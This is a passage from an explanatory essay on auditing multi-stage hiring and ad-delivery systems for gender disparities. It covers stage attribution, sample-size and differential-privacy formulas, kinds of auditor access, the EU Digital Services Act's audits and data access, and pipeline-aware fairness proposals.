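| Screening | 0.8 | 22% | 45 |

These shares are calculated with logarithms, which split the gap without giving extra credit to whichever stage is repaired first, so they are not shares of the 64 missing women. Equalizing delivery alone would add 36 women, application alone 4, and screening alone 9. Those add up to 49, and the other 15 are added only when more than one stage improves.

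The shares stop making sense when one stage widens the gap and another narrows it. With ratios of 0.5 and 1.25, the first stage accounts for 147% of the gap and the second for −47%. If the stages cancel exactly, the calculation divides by zero. An auditor of a process like the one in *Teal*, where later promotions offset an unequal test, should report both ratios instead.

Interactions between stages are a more serious problem. The table's figures hold only if, when the platform reaches twice as many women, the newly reached women apply at the same rate as the earlier ones. But a platform that looks for likely applicants may already have shown the ad to the most interested women. Suppose the newly reached women apply at half the earlier women's rate. The application ratio then falls from 0.9 to 0.675, and the overall ratio rises only to 0.54, not 0.72. Measured by the repair's effect, delivery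 accounts for about 40% of the gap on the log scale instead of 68%.

An auditor can learn how a stage affects the final outcome only by changing that stage and measuring the result. Imana and colleagues changed one stage by running the same ads with and without Meta's bid correction. Because the two versions differ only in that correction, the comparison captures how later stages respond, provided the auditor follows people to the final outcome. The earlier ad experiments stopped at delivery, so they could not show who would have applied or got a job.

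Switching off a stage takes some care because the platform still has to show ads to somebody. A sensible replacement for the delivery stage is a random choice among eligible users. The auditor should randomly assign ads or people to either the current system or the changed version, and run both at the same time. Testing whether two stages interact takes four versions: the current system, each change alone, and both changes together. Testing every combination of changes to seven stages would take 128 versions, so an auditor would have to concentrate on the pairs most likely to interact.

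Even a well-run test on one job ad may not predict the effect of changing delivery for all job ads. Changing delivery for one ad hardly affects rival ads, but if a platform changes it for all job ads, other advertisers may adjust their bids.

### How many people a test needs

An auditor who compares two ads first has to decide how small a gap matters. Suppose one ad's audience is 50% men and the other's is 55%. The auditor wants 99% confidence, meaning a 1% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this gap if it exists. The number of people each ad must reach is

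n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 2.576 for 99% confidence, z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of men. The first term is 11.68, the second is 0.4975, and the last is 0.0025, so n is about 2,300.

That is several times the 305 to 512 viewers of known gender per ad in the published LinkedIn counts, but it is still affordable. In the college-ad study, $50 reached at least 1,500 people, and at that rate 2,300 would cost at most about $77 per ad. The number needed grows quickly as the gap shrinks, from about 570 people per ad for a 10-point gap to about 58,000 for a 1-point gap.

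Final outcomes are much harder to test because so few people reach them. In the original supervisor example, 0.8% of eligible men passed screening. To detect a rate of 0.64% for women, which is an impact ratio of 0.8, an auditor would need about 65,000 eligible people in each group, but the job had 5,000. If the same ratio arose at delivery, with the ad reaching 40% of men and 32% of women, an auditor could detect it there with about 835 people per group.

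A practical reason to measure at the handovers between stages is that a single employer may never hire enough people to show a moderate gap in its final figures, even when the gap is obvious at an early stage. Combining 13 such jobs would supply the 65,000, but opposite gaps could cancel out.

### Four kinds of access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the companies allow.

| Access | What the auditor gains | Main weakness |
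|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word | Cannot see bids, predictions or most users |
| Totals from the company | Figures on real ads or applicants | The company's counts may be wrong, and totals rarely explain a gap |
| Queries that the platform runs | Direct answers about a chosen stage | The platform must run the real system honestly |
| Internal access | Records, models and the chance to try changes | Depends on an agreement or legal order, and can be slow |

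Outside tests take ingenuity as well as money. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022) point out that eight years passed between the first evidence of biased ad delivery, in 2013, and their own paired job ads in 2021. The method for job ads still doesn't carry over directly to housing. In their job-ad study, they suggested that platforms charge auditors less to run ads.

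Company totals are easy to check, but the check may not cover the data behind them. The firm that reviewed Meta's housing-ad figures could repeat the arithmetic but couldn't verify the underlying impressions. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits with different kinds of data. Using totals with a little random noise added for privacy, auditors could measure gaps between groups accurately but couldn't explain them. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, tended to hide disparities. Incomplete records also made auditors more likely to underestimate a gap than to exaggerate it, so a large gap found in poor data deserves attention.

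Imana and colleagues' 2022 proposal is a compromise between outside tests and internal access. The auditor recruits volunteers who state their gender, race or qualifications, then uploads an ad and a list of those volunteers. The platform scores the ad's relevance to each volunteer, counts how many people in each group received each score, adds noise to the counts and returns them. The auditor never sees an individual's score or the platform's code.

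The noise provides differential privacy, the protection that Meta also applies to its counts by group. Its formal definition is

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

D₁ and D₂ are two sets of records that differ by one person, M is the noisy query, and S is any set of possible answers. If ε is 0.2, adding or removing one person can raise the chance of any answer by at most about 22%. The noise would change each count by about five people on average. That hardly matters in a count of 1,000 but could badly distort a count of ten, which is why *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) warns that such noise can obscure small but meaningful effects in minority groups.

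Imana and colleagues prove that the price in sample size is moderate. The minimum number of qualified people per group is

without privacy: (2 ÷ α²) × ln(2AY ÷ δ)

with privacy: (8 ÷ α²) × ln(3AY ÷ δ)

where α is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, A is the number of groups, Y is the number of possible scores, and δ is the acceptable chance of error. For two groups, 100 possible scores, a 20-point limit and 95% confidence, the auditor needs 450 people per group without privacy and 1,879 with it, roughly four times as many.

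That example is too lenient to be a useful fairness test. It compares the shares of men and women at each exact score. Suppose the women's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 50 and the men's from 51 to 100. The gap at every score is 2 percentage points, far below the limit of 20, so the platform would pass even though every man outscored every woman. The researchers also describe a version that compares the shares above each score, which would catch this. Tightening the limit also matters, and at 5 percentage points the original formula requires about 30,000 people per group.

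The query also examines only the relevance predictions. It would miss cases where women don't see an ad because rival advertisers pay more to reach them, so it is another component audit. It also depends on the platform running the same system that it uses for real ads. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties would discourage cheating, as Volkswagen's penalties did after it broke emissions rules. An auditor could also run test ads in parallel and check whether the results agree. The researchers had not built the auditing system with a platform when they published the design.

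A simpler form of remote access has worked in a pilot. In 2023, outside researchers studied how the French video site Dailymotion recommends videos, using impression data that they could query but not see. They found that its algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Because Dailymotion had agreed to take part, the pilot doesn't show whether a reluctant platform would accept the method.

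Internal access allows the most thorough evaluation, but the system can change before the evaluation is finished. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, investigate its model for racial discrimination. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu et al., 2023) reports that the investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They then built models with many combinations of input features, looking for one that reduced the difference and still predicted well. They found a candidate with somewhat lower accuracy, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model.

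### What the EU's Digital Services Act has delivered

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most ambitious attempt so far to give auditors access by law. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines that more than 45 million people in the European Union use each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a search engine in August 2026.

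Each of these companies must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains that the auditor gives a separate opinion on every duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. That structure resembles a set of component audits. A platform could receive a positive opinion on each duty even if no one had measured who sees its job ads.

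Nineteen companies published the first DSA audits at the end of 2024. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the platforms themselves supplied some of the compliance benchmarks. The observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, also compared how eight platforms let influencers disclose advertising. Its *DSA Audits* reports that all eight were found compliant, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and checked it with different rigor.

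Auditors do find faults. KPMG, an accounting firm that carries out DSA audits, counted negative opinions in 43% of the 2024–2025 reports on one duty, which includes promptly notifying people who report illegal content. But auditors can check those notifications against a deadline, which is easier than establishing whether a recommender harms people.

A critical audit also doesn't guarantee that the company will fix the problem. The consulting firm FTI gave X unfavorable opinions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) recounts that X then hired a different auditor. In 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to verify all its users' ages.

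That second case comes from Scott and Jahangir (2026), who stress in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports don't establish whether companies keep users safe. In one of their examples, TikTok labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it is unclear how many AI-generated videos were on the platform, so the figure can't show what share was labeled. On advertising, the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the DSA has so far failed to make it clearer whether large platforms' safeguards work.

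The law's second route is researcher access, which could supply what the audits leave out. Since October 2025, academics have been able to apply for platforms' internal data through national regulators. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarizes a talk given then by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

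The conditions are demanding. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, study a "systemic risk", meet data-security standards and apply separately for each platform. One team applied for TikTok's data on the day the portal opened and was rejected about 80 working days later. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed five of seven conditions, although two team members had taken part in a pilot of the process.

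Researchers also have to guess what to request. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogs of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers have asked for the platforms' own A/B tests, among other records. These tests could be especially valuable, because a platform that has already switched a stage on and off may hold much of the evidence needed to attribute a gap to that stage.

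Enforcement has moved faster on public data, such as counts of likes and comments. The Commission has fined X and accepted commitments from AliExpress, and the law firm Slaughter and May reports preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta gave researchers inadequate access. Public data can help an auditor study posts that people saw, but it cannot show whom a platform passed over.

### Proposals for testing whole systems

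Black and colleagues advocate "pipeline-aware" fairness, which looks for the choice that caused an unfair result. The pipeline consists of deciding what to predict, collecting data, choosing features, training, testing and putting the model to use. When a model shows a disparity, the developers list the choices that might explain it, change one, measure the disparity again and repeat. A lender might find that changing the prediction target reduces the disparity more than any adjustment to the finished model.

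An end-to-end evaluation needs people who can form good hypotheses about what caused a harm, because an outcome figure alone is weak evidence of the cause. Black and colleagues tested this skill with 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, the students worked in teams to explain a harm and suggest remedies. Many gave vague answers, such as "biased data", or causes that couldn't have produced the harm. One team blamed disparities against Black families in child-welfare scores on a form that offered only three racial categories. A single class is limited evidence about professionals, though the researchers report similar difficulties among practitioners they have worked with.

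A 2023 paper surveyed the research and found that most work focused on the modeling stage. Few studies covered how developers choose the problem, how they monitor a system in use, or how the stages interact. The paper offered an online guide to existing methods and a first version of "pipeline cards", a tool to help developers take an end-to-end approach. It described a research agenda, not an established test.

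The US standards institute NIST evaluates finished applications in its ARIA program (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which it launched in May 2024 with a pilot on applications built around language models. Evaluators check what the application can do (model testing), have people try to make it fail (red teaming), and observe people using it in realistic conditions (field testing).

Comparing those results could help explain a fault like Grok's. An application that behaves well in model testing but badly in field testing may have a problem in its instructions, its surrounding software or the way people use it. But ARIA evaluates a single application. To extend it to the supervisor job, evaluators would have to connect tests of the ad platform, the screening software and the employer's interviews, which requires cooperation among organizations that may have no contract with one another.

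### The case against

The sample-size figures show that most single employers could not run a sound test of final hiring outcomes, and repeating it after every change would multiply the resources needed. A sensible plan would focus more on early stages that affect many people and use small, frequent checks to decide when a full test is worthwhile.

End-to-end figures also give little help with repairs. Dwork and colleagues rightly criticize them for offering no help in designing a particular stage, which is why the handover counts and the switching test belong in the list. A company that can design a first stage that stays fair under a declared range of later policies can avoid some retesting, but it still has to check that the later policies stay within that range.

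The supervisor job's ratios can be calculated without matching Facebook accounts to job applications, so privacy is a weaker objection than it first appears. The platform supplies only the numbers of eligible men and women and how many of each saw the ad, and the employer supplies the numbers who applied and passed. Matching becomes necessary when people can apply through another route, such as a friend's recommendation, or when an auditor wants to know whether the newly reached women apply less often. In those cases, matching records in a secure environment or using a panel of volunteers would expose fewer people's data than a full exchange of records.

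Divided ownership is harder to solve. An employer can write data requirements into a contract with a screening vendor, but it has little power over Meta. A vendor that wants to sell an audited tool has no reason to pay for a study of another company's ad delivery. Unless a regulator or a large customer can demand the missing counts, an honest evaluation will often be partial and list several stages as omitted.

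Some outcomes also arrive too late to be useful. A lender that wants to know whether it rejects reliable borrowers from one group might wait five years for loans to mature, and by then it will have replaced the model. The rejected applicants will also have no repayment record with the lender. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cutoff and track missed payments in the first year. Early payments are an imperfect substitute for full repayment records, so evaluators should treat the result as provisional and set a date to check it again.

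### When a component audit is enough

Some questions concern only one stage. A vendor that changes its screening software can run the old and new versions on the same applications to find out whether the new one treats applicants worse. An employer defending a compulsory test may also need evidence about that test alone, because after *Teal* balanced overall results are not a defense.

A component audit can also support a claim about the whole system if the other stages can't change the result. Suppose a city school draws names at random from a complete list of eligible children, offers every winner a place and admits nobody any other way. An audit of the list and the draw would cover everything that determines who gets an offer. If families first had to apply online, the same audit would miss children whose families didn't manage to apply.

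Acting on a fault requires less evidence than clearing a system. If a résumé tool rejects equally qualified women more often than men, the employer has reason to investigate without waiting for a study of ad delivery. It should check whether the difference deliberately corrects an earlier imbalance, and whether the law permits that. If the tool passes its audit, the employer can keep using it while finding out how many women saw the job ad.
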